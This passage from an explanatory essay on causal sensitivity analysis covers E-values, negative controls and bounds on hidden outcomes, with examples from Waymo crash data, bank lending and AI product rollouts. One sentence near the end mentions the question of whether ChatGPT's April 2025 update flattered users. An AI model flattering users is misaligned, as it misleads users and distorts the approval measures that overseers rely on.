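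Several hidden conditions could together have a larger effect than any one of them. For example, two that each triple the crash rate could together raise it ninefold. Hidden conditions may well explain part of the 82%, but it is hard to think of a set that would explain all of it.

The E-value for the interval matters most when crashes are few. In the early study by Kusano and colleagues, the human crash rate was 6.7 times Waymo's, which gives an E-value of 13, higher than the current one. But that study had only about three injury crashes, so the E-value for the interval is about 4.

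### Negative controls

A negative control can give some evidence about whether a hidden factor is present, which an E-value can't. The simplest kind is an outcome that the new version can't affect. If that outcome still differs between the groups, something other than the version caused the difference.

*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a well-known case in which older people who had a flu vaccination were less likely to go to hospital, but the difference was almost the same before the flu season as during it. A vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't circulating, so healthier people were probably more likely to get vaccinated.

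*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid negative control. The new version must not affect the control, and the hidden factors that distort the main comparison must also affect it.

A chatbot company could use failed file uploads as a check, if the upload finishes before the model sees the file. Suppose uploads fail 1% of the time for experts and 3% for novices, because novices more often pick unsupported formats. In the hypothetical rollout, uploads would fail 2.6% of the time for users of the old version and 1.4% for users of the new one. Neither version caused that gap, so the company should distrust the improvement on its dashboard.

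Dividing the result by the upload ratio corrects it too little, because expertise matters less for uploads than for tasks. Dividing the apparent advantage of 1.75 by the upload ratio of 1.86 gives a failure rate about 6% higher for the new version than for the old, but the true figure is 21%.

Failures from the week before the release would be a better control, because the new version can't have affected them. With both groups on the old version, the future volunteers would have failed on 3.6% of tasks and everyone else on 8.4%. The volunteers' rate rose to 4.8% after they switched. Unless something else changed for them that week, the new version raised their failure rate.

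A negative control can also mislead. Uploads would fail the first condition if the new version encouraged people to try larger files. Server outages would fail the second because they affect experts and novices alike, so equal outage rates wouldn't show that the groups being compared have the same mix of the two. *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a doctor's training affects both the choice of a heart procedure and the patient's later care. Measurements taken from patients beforehand can't reveal that factor, because they don't depend on the doctor's training. Data alone can't confirm that a control shares the relevant hidden factors.

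*Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, points out that even a valid control may differ between groups because of measurement error, and that two opposite biases may cancel and leave no difference. Using many controls helps with some of these problems. Bots and colleagues describe a method that estimates the typical size of the error from dozens of controls (37 and 67 in its two original applications) and widens the uncertainty in the main result to match. A large software product might have enough features that don't call the model to serve as these controls. Bots and colleagues also advise deciding beforehand how large a difference counts as a warning, which is sensible when millions of records make even trivial gaps statistically significant.

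### Bounds when past decisions hid the outcomes

Sometimes an earlier decision leaves the outcome itself missing for most people. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) studied 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months.

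The applicants without loans may have differed from borrowers in ways the bank didn't record. Some might have turned the loan down for a better offer from a rival, for example. With no assumptions about these applicants, the default rate if everyone had borrowed could be anywhere from 0.7% to 67%, because two thirds of the outcomes are unknown. Rambachan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that people without loans would have defaulted at least as often as borrowers with the same recorded details, but at most g times as often, and they then vary g.

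| Measure of a credit score trained on past borrowers | If nothing is hidden (g = 1) | With hidden factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (g = 2) |
| AUC, how well it ranks applicants | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (g = 1.5) |

An AUC of 0.575 is not much better than guessing, and 0.705 is respectable, so a modest hidden factor leaves the score's quality quite uncertain. Such a factor would also affect individual decisions. Rambachan and colleagues built a cautious score that assigned each applicant the highest default risk consistent with g = 2. If the bank lent only to the safest third, switching to this score would reverse its decision on 10.1% of applications.

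Some conclusions would take a stronger hidden factor to overturn. The original score's mean squared error was 24% higher for borrowers with below-median incomes, and the ranges for the two income groups did not overlap until g reached 1.69. The score might therefore be equally accurate for both groups only if people without loans could default at least 1.69 times as often as similar borrowers. The AUC was almost the same for both groups to begin with, so the finding depends on the measure of accuracy.

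A company that gives an AI agent only to customers it considers low-risk has the same gap in its records. When it compares two rules for granting access, it can ignore some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the current rule admits 300 of 1,000 customers and a proposed one also admits 300, of whom 250 are the same people. Neither rule admits 650 of the customers, so their unknown outcomes can't affect which rule is better. Only the 50 newly admitted customers add uncertainty. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that cancelling the shared unknowns gives tighter bounds on the difference between two rules than calculating a range for each and subtracting.

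### Criticisms of the E-value

The E-value is the easiest of these methods to use and to misuse. It doesn't show which hidden factors are plausible. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis examined 87 papers that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific factor that might have been missed, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the interval. Blum and colleagues also suspected that researchers report E-values mainly when the values make their results look robust.

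VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept much of this but reply that the alternative is often worse, because 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals didn't discuss unmeasured confounding. They want researchers to report the E-value for the interval, name the likely hidden factors, and compare the E-value with the strength of measured factors.

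Another objection is that the E-value only restates the risk ratio on a different scale. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) agree in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, but argue that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They also concede that several hidden factors together could easily exceed a large E-value, and say that researchers should look for better data in that case.

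Interpreting an E-value is now harder than calculating it. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) asked four language models to calculate 11 published E-values, and three got every one right. The fourth, DeepSeek V3, made small errors and answered all 11 times that hidden factors could "possibly" explain the result. The models could also draw different conclusions from the same E-value. For an E-value of 1.32, Claude 4.5 Opus rated a hidden explanation highly likely and ChatGPT-5 mini rated it possible.

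The comparison with measured factors seems the most useful of the proposed rules, because a large E-value in one field may be small in another. VanderWeele and colleagues note that risk ratios of 2 are much less common for death from any cause than for suicide, which has known risk factors with ratios of 5 or even 10. AI failures may also have strong risk factors. A coding agent might fail on 1% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so b for task difficulty would be 50, and an E-value of 5 would provide little reassurance. When b is that large, B is almost equal to a, so the company should find out how unevenly hard tasks are spread between the versions, perhaps by having someone grade the difficulty of a random sample from each.

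### Problems that these methods leave out

These calculations cannot make up for failing to measure an outcome. Even a very large E-value for users' approval of ChatGPT's April 2025 update would not have shown whether the model was flattering them.

Errors in counting can matter more than any confounder. In the independent study of Waymo, whether the cars looked better or worse than human drivers depended on which incidents were counted. Calculating an E-value assumes that the count is correct.

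Selection bias needs its own analysis. Cornfield and colleagues answered the objection that studies had enrolled unusually healthy non-smokers by arguing that the gap in death rates should then have shrunk as the studies went on. Zwahlen notes that the link between smoking and lung cancer instead grew stronger. METR could not make a similar check on the tasks that programmers withheld, because it had no record of them.

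A change in the target population is another separate problem. In the invented rollout, even a randomised test among the volunteers would have understated the harm to ordinary users. Testing the new version on a random sample of ordinary users would correct this error, but a stronger result among the volunteers would not.
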